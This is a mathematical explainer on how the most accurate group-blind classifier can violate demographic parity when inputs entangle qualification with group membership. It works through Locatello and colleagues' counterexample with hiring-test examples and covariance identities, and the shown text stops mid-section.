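# Why a perfect classifier can violate demographic parity when sensitive attributes are entangled in the inputs

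## The claim and the terms it uses

A classifier satisfies demographic parity when it gives positive predictions at the same rate in every group defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) points out that many legal and professional frameworks rely on this criterion, partly because an auditor can check it without knowing which predictions were correct. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best possible classifier can violate demographic parity even when the quality to be predicted is equally common in every group.

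In a hypothetical hiring case, an employer has 200 applicants, 100 each from groups A and B, and exactly half of each group is qualified. The employer cannot observe qualification directly and has only the result of a timed written test in the language that group A speaks at home and group B learned at school. The result therefore reflects both competence and fluency.

| | A, qualified | A, unqualified | B, qualified | B, unqualified | Total |
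|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 45 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 100 |
| Fail | 5 | 35 | 15 | 45 | 100 |

Of the 100 applicants who pass the test, 80 are qualified, and of the 100 who fail, 20 are. If an employer sees only the test result, the most accurate rule is to accept everyone who passes and reject everyone who fails. This rule misclassifies 40 of the 200 applicants. It accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B, although the two groups are equally qualified.

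### Definitions

The target, y, is the quantity the classifier tries to predict. Here, y = 1 for a qualified applicant and y = 0 for an unqualified one. The sensitive attribute, s, is the applicant's group. The input, x, is what the classifier receives, here a pass or a fail. In other applications, x may be raw data, such as a photograph, or a representation, which is a list of numbers that another model computed from raw data. The classifier's prediction is ŷ. A group's base rate, b, is the share of its members with y = 1, and it is 0.5 in both groups of applicants.

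Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. For a yes-or-no target, independence of y and s amounts to equal base rates:

P(y = 1 | s = A) = P(y = 1 | s = B).

Demographic parity is the same condition with the prediction in place of the target:

P(ŷ = 1 | s = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = B).

The parity gap is the difference between the two sides of this second equation. It is 20 percentage points for the employer who accepts everyone who passes. So the prediction depends on the group, even though the target is independent of the group and the classifier predicts the target as well as the input allows.

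Conditional independence is independence among cases that share some further feature. It can be stated using two probabilities. The posterior, η(x), is the probability that y = 1 given the input x. In the hiring case, η(pass) = 0.8 and η(fail) = 0.2. The group posterior, η_s(x), is the probability that y = 1 given both the input and the group. The target and the sensitive attribute are conditionally independent given x when η_s(x) = η(x) for every input and group. In the hiring case, this means that group membership adds no information about qualification among applicants with the same test result. Independence does not imply conditional independence, nor does conditional independence imply independence.

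The employer's rule is group-blind, meaning that, unlike a group-aware rule, it does not take s as an input. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) dismiss this approach, "fairness through unawareness", as ineffective because the omitted attribute can often be predicted from other features. The test result is one such feature, since 60 of the 100 passes belong to group A. An input is entangled when it mixes y and s so that neither can be determined separately, as a pass mixes competence with fluency. Locatello and colleagues also assume that nobody records s, perhaps for privacy reasons, so only group-blind rules are available.

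Demographic parity entered machine learning as a remedy for bad labels. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) considered training data whose labels depend on an attribute without justification, because the data came from sources with different labelling criteria or from a biased decision process. A classifier trained on such data reproduces the dependence, so they required its predictions to be independent of the attribute. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called the property "statistical parity" and said it holds when the people who receive a given classification have the same demographics as the whole population. Their formal definition allows a deviation up to a chosen limit, and when there are only two possible outcomes, this deviation is the size of the parity gap. They also argued that parity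 is inadequate as a definition of fairness. Unlike the labels Calders and colleagues considered, those in the hiring case are correct and unrelated to group, and the gap enters through the input.

### Three meanings of "perfect"

How surprising the 2019 result is depends largely on what "perfect classifier" means. The term can refer to at least three rules, and each has a different parity gap in the hiring case.

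An error-free classifier is one whose prediction always equals the target. If y and s are independent, it satisfies parity, and the proof takes two lines:

P(ŷ = 1 | s) = P(y = 1 | s), because ŷ = y;

P(y = 1 | s) = P(y = 1) = b, because y and s are independent.

Every group then has a positive-prediction rate of b. So if "perfect" means never wrong, a perfect classifier does satisfy parity, and an employer who never misjudged anyone would accept 50 applicants from each group. But no one can build that classifier from the test, because qualified and unqualified applicants get the same results.

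A posterior-matching classifier predicts 1 with probability η(x). With this rule, the employer would accept an applicant with probability 0.8 if they passed the test and 0.2 if they failed. This is the "perfect classifier" of the 2019 theorem, which Locatello and colleagues define by the condition p(ŷ | x) = p(y | x). Its expected acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 in group A and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 in group B. The classifier is perfect in the sense that it matches the probability of each label at each input, but it errs on 32% of applicants, whereas accepting everyone who passes and rejecting everyone who fails errs on 20%. Its expected acceptance rate in a group equals the group's average posterior, so the result also applies to a model that reports η(x) as a score instead of making random decisions.

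A thresholded Bayes classifier predicts 1 when η(x) exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 1/2, it predicts the more likely label for every input, which gives the lowest error rate possible from x. The employer who accepts everyone who passes is using this rule. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses "Bayes optimal" only for a version of this rule that includes the group among its inputs, and notes that the rule may violate fairness constraints. Locatello and colleagues use the same phrase for the posterior-matching classifier when summarising their theorem, so anyone comparing results across papers has to check which rule the phrase refers to.

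| Classifier | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Parity gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free (impossible from this test) | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0% |
| Posterior-matching | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 32% |
| Thresholded Bayes, cut-off 1/2 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 20% |

The three rules coincide when x determines y, that is, when η(x) is always 0 or 1. The lottery is then no longer random, and the cut-off only has to separate 0s from 1s, so both rules return y and the two-line proof applies to them. If base rates are equal, a gap can arise only where x leaves some doubt about y.

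### When base rates differ

Accuracy and parity also conflict when the target is more common in one group than in the other. This conflict is better known and does not depend on entangled inputs. Hardt and colleagues point out that if loan default is correlated with group membership, even the ideal predictor ŷ = y violates parity. In a hypothetical example from Bargh and colleagues, 2,000 of a mortgage lender's 6,000 applicants with long work experience repaid on time (33%), compared with 200 of its 2,000 young workers (10%). A lender that predicted every repayment correctly would have a parity gap of 23 percentage points.

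A classifier that closes such a gap must make errors. Suppose both groups have the same positive-prediction rate r. In a group with base rate b_s, the share of wrong predictions is at least the distance between r and b_s, because the share of people predicted positive differs from the share who are positive by that much. The distances from r to the two base rates add up to at least the difference between the base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of at least half that difference. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states this bound for representations that satisfy parity; for the mortgage lender, it means errors on at least 11.7% of one group. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound on the joint error of the two groups under the same conditions.

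When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity also conflicts with other fairness criteria. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires every group to have the same true-positive rate (the share of qualified people whom the classifier accepts) and the same false-positive rate (the share of unqualified people whom it accepts). Calibration requires that a share r of the people who receive a score of r have a positive target; calibration by group requires this within each group.

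Bargh and colleagues show that parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is random. A group s with base rate b_s has a positive-prediction rate of t·b_s + f·(1 − b_s), where t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate. If both groups share t and f, as equalized odds requires, the parity gap is (t − f)(b_A − b_B). With unequal base rates, this gap is zero only when t = f, which means that the classifier accepts unqualified and qualified people at the same rate. In one setting of the mortgage example, the bank preselects 30% of the applicants who will repay and 30% of those who will not, in both groups. This meets both criteria, but preselection does not help predict who will repay.

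Equal base rates do not guarantee that the best classifier for a particular, imperfect input satisfies parity. They do ensure that the error-free classifier satisfies it, that the lower bound on error is zero, and that any classifier with equalized odds has a parity gap of zero. But a lower bound of zero means only that parity no longer forces errors by itself, and a classifier can lack equalized odds even when base rates are equal. By accepting everyone who passes the test, the employer accepts 90% of the qualified applicants in group A and 70% of those in group B, along with 30% and 10% of the unqualified. The groups' acceptance rates therefore differ by 20 points among both qualified and unqualified applicants. Since half of each group is qualified, the parity gap is the average of these two differences, which is also 20 points.

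### How a common effect links independent causes

The structure behind the hiring case is a small causal graph, in which an arrow stands for a direct influence:

y → x ← s

Qualification (y) and group (s) both affect the test result (x), group through fluency in the language of the test. Neither y nor s affects the other, and no third factor influences both, so they are independent. Locatello and colleagues assume this arrangement, with further independent factors also affecting x through a mixing process that the modeller does not know. The prediction depends on y and s only through x.

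Statisticians call a variable with two arrows pointing into it in a causal diagram a collider. Two independent causes generally become dependent once one knows their common effect. For example, a car that will not start may have a flat battery or an empty tank. Even if these faults are unrelated across all cars, they are linked among cars that will not start. A mechanic who finds fuel in the tank has more reason to suspect the battery, and one who finds the tank empty has less, because the empty tank already explains why the car will not start.

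A pass on the employer's test likewise has two possible explanations, competence and an advantage in language. Group B applicants lack the language advantage, so a pass is stronger evidence of competence for them. In group B, 35 of the 40 applicants who pass are qualified (87.5%), compared with 45 of 60 in group A (75%). Among applicants who fail, 25% of group B and 12.5% of group A are qualified. Qualification is independent of group across all 200 applicants, but it depends on group among those who pass and among those who fail.

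A group-blind classifier must give the same score to everyone with the same result. The score of 0.8 for a pass is too high for group A, where the true figure is 0.75, and too low for group B, where it is 0.875. The score of 0.2 for a fail is also too high for group A and too low for group B. Although the score is calibrated over all applicants, it is miscalibrated within each group. Each group's errors go in the same direction at both results, so they do not cancel, and the average score is 0.56 in group A and 0.44 in group B, although half of each group is qualified. With other inputs, the score could be too high for group A at one value of x and too low at another, making the two groups' averages equal. Dependence between y and s given x therefore removes the guarantee of parity but does not force a violation.

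## The smallest counterexample, worked through

Locatello and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that if x is entangled with s and y, a perfect classifier, meaning one with p(ŷ | x) = p(y | x), "does not imply demographic parity". In their setting, y and s generate x through an unknown mixing process (y → x ← s). The sensitive attribute s is never observed. A model first learns a representation from x alone, and a developer then trains a classifier on that representation using labels for y, which become available only at this stage. The intended applications include general-purpose representations learned from large image collections and a robot's model of its surroundings built from video. The theorem also covers classifiers that work directly on raw data, since raw data are themselves an entangled representation.

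A single example of a perfect classifier that violates demographic parity is enough to prove that perfect classification does not imply parity. The proof in the paper's appendix gives such an example with three binary variables. No smaller example exists, because each variable must be able to take at least two values.

### An input of one bit

In the construction, y equals 1 with probability b and s equals 1 with probability q. The two are independent, and both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The input is

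x = min(y, s).

The minimum of two bits is 1 only when both bits are 1, so x is the logical AND of the target and the sensitive attribute.

An extreme version of the employer's test has this structure. The test is flawless for anyone who can read it, but nobody in group B reads the language. Group A has s = 1 and group B has s = 0. Qualified members of A pass, unqualified members of A fail, and everyone in B fails. With 100 applicants in each group and half of each group qualified, b and q are both 1/2. Fifty applicants pass, all of them qualified, so η(1) = 1. Of the 150 who fail, 50 are qualified, so η(0) = 1/3.

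| Applicants | y | s | Number | x | Chance of acceptance, posterior-matching | Decision with cut-off 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group A | 1 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| Unqualified, group A | 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 1/3 | Reject |
| Qualified, group B | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1/3 | Reject |
| Unqualified, group B | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1/3 | Reject |

Qualified members of group B are at a disadvantage because their input is identical to that of every unqualified applicant, so any rule that uses only x must give them all the same chance of acceptance. The posterior-matching classifier always accepts qualified members of A, but it accepts qualified members of B, and unqualified applicants from either group, with probability 1/3. The overall acceptance rates are therefore 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B.

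Among applicants who fail, qualification depends on group, as it did with the original test. Every member of A who fails is unqualified, so the group posterior is 0. For a member of B, failing gives no information about qualification, so the group posterior stays at the base rate of 1/2. The pooled score of 1/3 is therefore too high for A and too low for B. No error at x = 1 offsets this, because everyone who passes belongs to A and is qualified.

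### The proof by contradiction

Locatello and colleagues begin by supposing that the posterior-matching classifier does satisfy parity:

P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0).

They then split each side according to the value of x. Given x, the prediction no longer depends on s, because the classifier receives nothing else. (The paper cites the causal Markov condition, by which a variable is independent of everything it does not influence, once its direct causes are known.) Each group's positive-prediction rate is therefore a weighted average of the classifier's acceptance probabilities:

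P(ŷ = 1 | s) = P(ŷ = 1 | x = 0) P(x = 0 | s) + P(ŷ = 1 | x = 1) P(x = 1 | s).

The classifier is posterior-matching, so η(0) and η(1) can replace the two acceptance probabilities. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

η(0) [P(x = 0 | s = 1) − P(x = 0 | s = 0)] + η(1) [P(x = 1 | s = 1) − P(x = 1 | s = 0)] = 0.

Up to this point the argument holds for any one-bit input. The minimum now supplies the numbers. When s = 1, x equals y, so x is 1 with probability b and 0 with probability 1 − b. When s = 0, x is always 0. And η(1) = 1, because x can be 1 only if y is. The equation becomes

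η(0) [(1 − b) − 1] + 1 · [b − 0] = 0, or b (1 − η(0)) = 0.

Since b is greater than 0, parity requires η(0) = 1. In the hiring case, everyone who fails the test would have to be qualified.

The rest of the proof rules out η(0) = 1. If η(0) were 1, the probability that x = 0 and y = 1 would equal the probability that x = 0. The probability that x = 0 and y = 1 is b(1 − q), since a qualified applicant has x = 0 only if they belong to group B. The probability that x = 0 is 1 − bq, since everyone has x = 0 except the qualified members of A. Setting the two equal gives b = 1, which contradicts the assumption that b is below 1. For the 200 applicants, the same equation would be 50 = 150.

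The proof uses the independence of y and s twice, first to set P(x = 1 | s = 1) to b and again to write the share of qualified members of B as b(1 − q). Independence also makes the example interesting, because with unequal base rates even an error-free classifier would violate parity, and we could explain the violation without looking at the input.

### How large the gap is

The contradiction shows that the gap is not zero without giving its size, but the size takes only one more step. Before anyone sets it to zero, the left-hand side of the last equation is the parity gap itself, b(1 − η(0)). The posterior at x = 0 is the share of qualified people among those who fail:

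η(0) = P(y = 1, x = 0) / P(x = 0) = b(1 − q) / (1 − bq).

Substituting this into b(1 − η(0)) gives

parity gap = b(1 − b) / (1 − bq).

For b = q = 1/2, the formula gives 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, the difference between the rates of 2/3 and 1/3. The formula is positive for every b and q strictly between 0 and 1, so the posterior-matching classifier violates demographic parity on this input for every such base rate and group size.

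The gap depends on the relative size of the groups, even though their base rates do not. With b = 1/2, the gap is 26 percentage points when group A makes up 10% of applicants, 33 points when it makes up half, and 45 points when it makes up 90%. As group B shrinks, unqualified members of A make up a larger share of the people who fail. This lowers the posterior at x = 0 for everyone, including members of B, although nothing about them has changed. As B's share of applicants approaches zero, so does its acceptance rate, and the gap approaches b.

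The classifier's overall acceptance rate doesn't show any of this. That rate is bq + (1 − bq)η(0), which simplifies to b. In the hiring case, an auditor who compared the share of applicants accepted with the share qualified would find both at 50%, because group A's excess exactly offsets group B's shortfall.

### The same input with a cut-off

Few employers would use a lottery to accept failed applicants. The more usual decision rule is the thresholded Bayes classifier, here with a cut-off of 1/2, which minimises error.

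At x = 1 the posterior is 1, so this rule always accepts. Everything then turns on η(0). If η(0) is below 1/2, the rule rejects everyone who fails, accepting a share b of group A and nobody from group B. The parity gap is b, which is larger than the posterior-matching classifier's. If η(0) is above 1/2, the rule accepts everyone who fails as well as everyone who passes, and the gap is zero. Rearranging η(0) < 1/2 gives the dividing line:

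b < 1 / (2 − q).

The right-hand side is always more than 1/2, so the rule has a gap of b whenever half or fewer of the applicants are qualified. For two groups of equal size, the threshold is b = 2/3.

| Base rate b (q = 1/2) | η(0) | Gap, posterior-matching | Gap, cut-off 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 18 points | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 33 points | 50 points |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 34 points | 60 points |
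| 0.7 | 0.54 | 32 points | 0 points |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 27 points | 0 points |

In the last row, 160 of the 200 applicants are qualified, 80 in each group. Only the 80 qualified applicants from group A pass. Of the 120 who fail, 80 are qualified, so an employer would make 80 mistakes by rejecting them and 40 by accepting them. Accepting everyone is therefore the most accurate policy available, and it satisfies parity because it accepts both groups at the same rate. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* also uses the fact that constant predictors satisfy parity by definition.

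The posterior-matching gap changes smoothly with the base rate, but the gap under a cut-off jumps. With equal groups, the cut-off gap is 66 points at a base rate of 0.66 and zero at 0.67. At exactly 2/3, accepting the applicants who fail produces as many errors as rejecting them. Both rules are then the most accurate possible, but one satisfies parity and the other has a gap of 67 points, so the tie-breaking convention determines whether the classifier satisfies parity.

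The cut-off of 1/2 also depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, use a more general measure of error, which gives weight c to accepting someone unqualified and weight 1 − c to rejecting someone qualified. The best unconstrained rule then accepts when η(x) is at least c. In the hiring case, with η(0) = 1/3, the best rule for an employer with c = 0.4 accepts only those who pass and has a gap of 50 points. With the same input and applicants, the best rule for an employer with c = 0.3, who gives more weight to rejecting someone qualified, accepts everyone and has no gap.

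Theorem 1 therefore does not apply as stated to thresholded classifiers, which its definition of "perfect" excludes unless x determines y. A similar statement about them is true, since the case b = q = 1/2 shows that minimizing errors does not guarantee parity. But the published proof reaches a contradiction for every b below 1, which would be false for a thresholded classifier. Whether this example works against a thresholded rule depends on which side of the cut-off η(0) falls.

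### Why no group-blind rule can use this input fairly

Both classifiers are instances of a general group-blind rule, which accepts with some probability α₁ when x = 1 and some probability α₀ when x = 0. In group A, x is 1 for a share b of people, so the acceptance rate is bα₁ + (1 − b)α₀. In group B, x is always 0 and the rate is α₀. The difference is

parity gap = b(α₁ − α₀).

This is zero only if α₁ = α₀, so a group-blind rule satisfies parity on this input only if it accepts everyone, rejects everyone, or chooses at random without using the input.

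*An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) gives a lemma that leads to the same conclusion by another route. To check parity for a group-blind score, one can cancel whatever the two groups' input distributions have in common and compare only what remains. In the hiring case, half of group A and all of group B have x = 0, so cancelling leaves half of A at x = 1 and half of B at x = 0. Parity requires the score to have the same distribution over both remainders. Each remainder has a single input value, so the scores at the two values must be equal.

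With b = q = 1/2, the price in accuracy is easy to calculate. A quarter of applicants pass, and accepting them is always right. Another quarter fail despite being qualified, and half fail and are unqualified. The share of correct decisions is therefore

0.25α₁ + 0.25α₀ + 0.5(1 − α₀) = 0.5 + 0.25(α₁ − α₀).

The parity gap in this case is 0.5(α₁ − α₀), so the accuracy of every group-blind rule on this input is 0.5 plus half the gap. Reducing the gap by two percentage points therefore lowers accuracy by one. The thresholded Bayes classifier has a gap of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the posterior-matching classifier has a gap of 0.33 and an accuracy of 0.67. At parity, accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

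The loss of accuracy falls entirely on group A. Under the cut-off, the employer judges every member of A and half of the members of B correctly. Under any rule that ignores the test, the employer judges half of each group correctly. Drawing lots would at least give qualified members of B some chance of a job, whereas rejecting everyone would achieve parity without helping any of them.

The two groups have the same base rate, so a difference in base rates cannot explain this loss of accuracy. Under parity, the lower bound on the groups' combined error is the difference between their base rates, which is zero here, yet the combined error is 50% + 50%. The bound allows for a classifier with access to y, but the employer has only x. Because x is informative about qualification only by picking out people who are both qualified and in group A, the employer cannot remove the information about group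 and keep the information about qualification.

Any attempt to clean the input before classifying fails for the same reason. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, prove that if a representation has the same distribution in every group, then any group-blind classifier built on it satisfies parity. But a representation computed from one bit either keeps the two values distinct, which makes it equivalent to the original input, or merges them into a constant. Only the constant has the same distribution in both groups. Parikh and colleagues advise against enforcing invariance when base rates are far from equal. In this example the base rates are identical, and enforcing it still removes all the information the classifier could have used.

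(The cost is not always so high. If the base rate is above the dividing line of 1/(2 − q), the most accurate rule already ignores x, and parity costs nothing. At base rates of 1/2 or less, the cost in accuracy is bq, the share of people for whom x = 1.)

### How far the example reaches

Locatello and colleagues describe the construction as a worst case and ask readers to interpret it with care. They write that in such instances good and fair predictions may be impossible whatever the representation, and that real data may satisfy assumptions that the example breaks. They add in a footnote that even disentanglement may not help. The one-bit input shows why. A disentangled representation would need one coordinate that tracks qualification alone, but the mixing has destroyed the information needed to compute it. The 150 applicants who fail all have x = 0, so no function of x can separate the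 50 who are qualified from the 100 who are not.

Mixing can also scramble information without destroying it. The pixels of a photograph may depend on both y and s in a complicated way and still determine y completely. The posterior-matching classifier then makes no errors, and it satisfies parity because the base rates are equal. Learning from such data is difficult, but not impossible as in the example.

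When the input has more than one bit, a useful rule can sometimes satisfy parity. Suppose the employer also receives a reference letter, which is favourable for 70% of qualified applicants and 30% of unqualified ones in both groups. Hiring on the letter alone accepts half of each group and is right 70% of the time, only slightly less often than hiring on the test. The argument that parity requires ignoring x therefore applies to the test result, but not to everything an employer might know.

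For continuous inputs, Chzhen and Schreuder construct a family of non-constant group-blind scores that satisfy parity. They divide the inputs into those more typical of one group, those more typical of the other, and those equally typical of both. Within each of the first two sets, they use the original scores to rank the inputs left over after cancelling, and they give the same new score to the same rank in both sets. This requires original scores that vary continuously within each set, so it doesn't work in the one-bit example, where each set is a single point. Chzhen and Schreuder consider their rule unsuitable for real use because it relies on guessing a person's group from the input and treats people badly when the guess is wrong. Divol and Gaucher find that, for two groups and under mild assumptions, the most accurate group-blind score that satisfies parity also depends on an estimate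 of which group x is likely to come from, along with η(x). A richer input may therefore allow parity only through scores that nobody would want to use.

Theorem 1 is also weaker than it may sound. "Does not imply" means that some entangled input can produce a violation, not that every one does, so one example is enough to prove it. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Locatello and colleagues correctly wrote that "accuracy does not always lead to fairness". In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) similarly concludes from the theorem that choosing the most accurate of several models is not guaranteed to yield a fairer one than choosing at random.

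An entangled input on which parity holds is as easy to build as one on which it fails. Let x be 1 when y and s differ and 0 when they agree, with b = 1/2 and 90% of people in group A (s = 1). For example, suppose qualified applicants tick the left-hand box on an employer's form, but group B's version has the boxes reversed and nobody records which version an applicant used. Half of each group ticks each box. A left-hand tick (x = 0) means a 90% chance of being qualified and a right-hand tick a 10% chance, so the average posterior is 0.5 in both groups and the posterior-matching classifier has no parity gap. The thresholded Bayes classifier accepts everyone who ticks the left-hand box, so it has no parity gap either, even though it classifies everyone in group A correctly and everyone in group B incorrectly.

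## When average predicted scores are equal across groups

The reversed tick-box form and the one-bit test both mix qualification with group, but the posterior-matching classifier satisfies parity only on the form. Comparing each group's positive-prediction rate with its base rate shows why.

### An exact test

The posterior-matching classifier's acceptance rate in group s is the group's average posterior, E[η(X) | s]. (E stands for an average, and X, Y and S are the input, target and group of a randomly drawn person.)

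The base rate is an average too. Among members of group s with input x, the share who are qualified is η_s(x), so averaging η_s(x) over the whole group gives b_s. Adding and subtracting this average gives

E[η(X) | s] = b_s + E[η(X) − η_s(X) | s].

The last term is the group's average over-prediction, the amount by which the pooled score exceeds the true figure for that group. If the base rates are equal, they cancel when we subtract one group's rate from the other's, so the parity gap is the difference in average over-prediction.

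For the employer's original test, the numbers are as follows.

| Group and result | Share of group | Pooled score | Share qualified | Over-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pass | 60% | 0.8 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| A, fail | 40% | 0.2 | 0.125 | +0.075 |
| B, pass | 40% | 0.8 | 0.875 | −0.075 |
| B, fail | 60% | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Group A's average over-prediction is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.06, and group B's is −0.06. The difference of 0.12 is the 12-point gap of the posterior-matching classifier.

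Because η is correct on average over all applicants, the groups' over-predictions, weighted by group size, sum to zero, so they can be equal only if each is zero. When base rates are equal, the posterior-matching classifier therefore satisfies parity exactly when every group's average score equals its base rate. This is weaker than calibration by group, which requires each group's average outcome to match the score at every score value.

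### The gap as a covariance

We can also write the same gap in terms of the covariance of y and s among people with the same input. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For two yes-or-no variables, it is positive if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and negative if they occur together less often.

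As in the two-bit example, s is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and q is the share of people in A. For a binary s, the difference between the two groups' averages of any quantity is its covariance with s divided by q(1 − q). For the score, this means

parity gap = Cov(η(X), S) / (q(1 − q)).

The law of total covariance splits the covariance of y and s into a part within input values and a part between them:

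Cov(Y, S) = E[Cov(Y, S | X)] + Cov(E[Y | X], E[S | X]).

The left-hand side is zero, because y and s are independent. On the right, E[Y | X] is η(X). Replacing S with its average at each input does not change its covariance with a quantity that depends only on the input, so the last term equals Cov(η(X), S). Hence Cov(η(X), S) = −E[Cov(Y, S | X)], and

parity gap = −E[Cov(Y, S | X)] / (q(1 − q)).

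At each result on the employer's test, people in A are less likely to be qualified than people in B, so the conditional covariance is negative and the gap favours A. In the two-bit example with b = q = 1/2, the covariance is 0 at x = 1 and −1/9 at x = 0, which includes three quarters of people. The average covariance is therefore −1/12. Dividing it by 1/4 and changing the sign gives the gap of 1/3.

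Writing π(x) for the share of group A among people with input x, the covariance at a single input is

Cov(Y, S | X = x) = π(x)(1 − π(x))(η_A(x) − η_B(x)).

An input value therefore contributes to the gap only if it occurs in both groups and the people who have it are qualified at different rates in each group. For a given difference in rates, the contribution is largest when the people with that value are split evenly between the groups.

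The gap also equals Cov(η(X), π(X)) / (q(1 − q)), so parity holds when inputs that indicate qualification do not, on balance, also indicate membership in one group. The employer's test fails this condition because a pass raises the probability of being qualified from 0.5 to 0.8 and the probability of belonging to A from 0.5 to 0.6. Computing the gap this way does not require records that contain both y and s for the same person, since η and π can be estimated from separate data on the same population.

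If the base rates differ, Cov(Y, S) is no longer zero, and the formula gains a term:

parity gap = (b_A − b_B) − E[Cov(Y, S | X)] / (q(1 − q)).

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived an equivalent identity for a different purpose. US lenders have to show that they do not discriminate by race, but they generally cannot ask applicants for credit cards or car loans what race they are. Regulators have therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses. Chen and colleagues proposed counting each lending decision towards a group in proportion to the applicant's probability of belonging to it, and they proved that the resulting approval rate for group u is off by

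−E[Cov(1[A = u], Y | Z)] / P(A = u),

where Z is the information used to guess the group, A is the true group, Y is the lending decision and 1[A = u] is 1 for members of u and 0 for everyone else. If we treat the decision as the target and Z as the input, their estimate is the average posterior in group u, and its error is the group's average over-prediction. The formula also covers more than two groups.

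One of their hypothetical examples shows how the extra term behaves when base rates differ. A rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group a and 30 from group b, and a poor one has 30 and 70. The lender approves 70% of a and 80% of b in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of a and 30% of b in the poor one. Overall, it approves 55% of a and 45% of b, a difference of 10 points. A model that predicts approval from the neighbourhood alone gives scores of 0.73 and 0.27, which average 0.592 in group a and 0.408 in group b. This difference is larger, at 18.4 points, because the model doesn't account for the higher approval rate of b within each neighbourhood. In real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that the weighted estimate tended to understate the true gap. There, applicants from the advantaged group were approved more often than others in the same place, so the covariance was positive.

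### Inputs that keep the averages equal

From here on, base rates are equal again. If every input determines y, the conditional covariance is zero at each input, so its average is also zero. This is the case for the photograph whose pixels determine y, however strongly they also reflect s.

The covariance is also zero at every input if the input reveals s. This is more surprising, since it means that an input can cause a gap by containing too little information about the group. Suppose the employer's records show the language of each applicant's schooling, which identifies the group, next to the original test result. The posterior then takes the group-specific values of 0.75 and 0.125 in A and 0.875 and 0.25 in B. Its average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5 in A and 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.5 in B. The 12-point gap disappears, and the classifier's error rate falls slightly, from 32%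 to 31.25%. Deleting the language from the records would bring the gap back. (The result is specific to average scores. An employer who accepts everyone with a score above 1/2 would still accept all who pass and nobody else, with a gap of 20 points.)

Predictions from an input that reveals neither y nor s can still satisfy parity if the input separates into a part that depends only on y and a part that depends only on s. Locatello and colleagues use this case to explain why disentangled representations might help. For example, an employer who has the reference letter and a postcode that depends only on group predicts qualification best by ignoring the postcode. The letter alone gives both groups the same average score.

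The two parts must also have independent sources of noise. Suppose applicants upload a file that contains a reference if they are qualified and a language certificate if they belong to group A. Half of the uploads fail at random, and the employer then sees neither document. The employer can be certain that anyone with a reference is qualified and that anyone with only a certificate is unqualified. If the groups are the same size and half of each is qualified, 125 of every 200 applicants show no documents. Of those 125, 50 are qualified, so they all get a score of 0.4. An unqualified member of B whose upload worked therefore gets 0.4, while an unqualified member of A whose upload worked shows a certificate and gets 0. The average score is 0.45 in A and 0.55 in B. Each document on its own depends on only one of the two factors, but their noise is not independent because a failed upload hides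 both.

Finally, the covariance can be positive at some inputs and negative at others, with an average of zero. Take the form with reversed boxes, where x is the exclusive OR of y and s, and suppose that half of the applicants belong to each group. People with x = 0 are qualified members of A and unqualified members of B, so the covariance among them is b(1 − b). People with x = 1 are unqualified members of A and qualified members of B, so the covariance among them is −b(1 − b). Each value of x covers half of the applicants, so the average is zero and parity holds. This happens even though the input is as entangled as it could be, since anyone who knows x can work out y from s or s from y.

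Parity holds in this case because the tick doesn't help predict the outcome, so everyone's score is b. But the covariances can also cancel when the tick is useful. In the earlier version of the form, with 90% of applicants in group A and a base rate of 1/2, they cancelled even though the scores were 0.9 and 0.1.

Whether the differences cancel depends on the proportions of people in each category. For the reversed form, the gap is zero only if the groups are of equal size or the base rate is 1/2. If 80% of applicants belong to A and 80% of each group is qualified, the scores are 0.94 for x = 0 and 0.5 for x = 1. They average 0.85 in A and 0.59 in B, a gap of 26 points, even though the form and the way people fill it in have not changed. By contrast, an input that determines y, determines s or separates into two independent parts gives equal averages for any group sizes and any common base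 rate.

### A limit on the size of the gap

Real inputs rarely meet any of these conditions exactly. Any limit on the gap then has to come from the distance between η(x) and η_s(x), which measures how much knowing the group would improve prediction.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, study both quantities under other names. They call E[Y | X] the uncalibrated Bayes score and E[Y | X, A], where A is the group, the calibrated Bayes score. These are η and η_s. Suppose we judge a score by its squared error, the average of (score − y)². Adding the group to the inputs then reduces the squared error of the best score by

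R = E[(η(X) − η_S(X))²].

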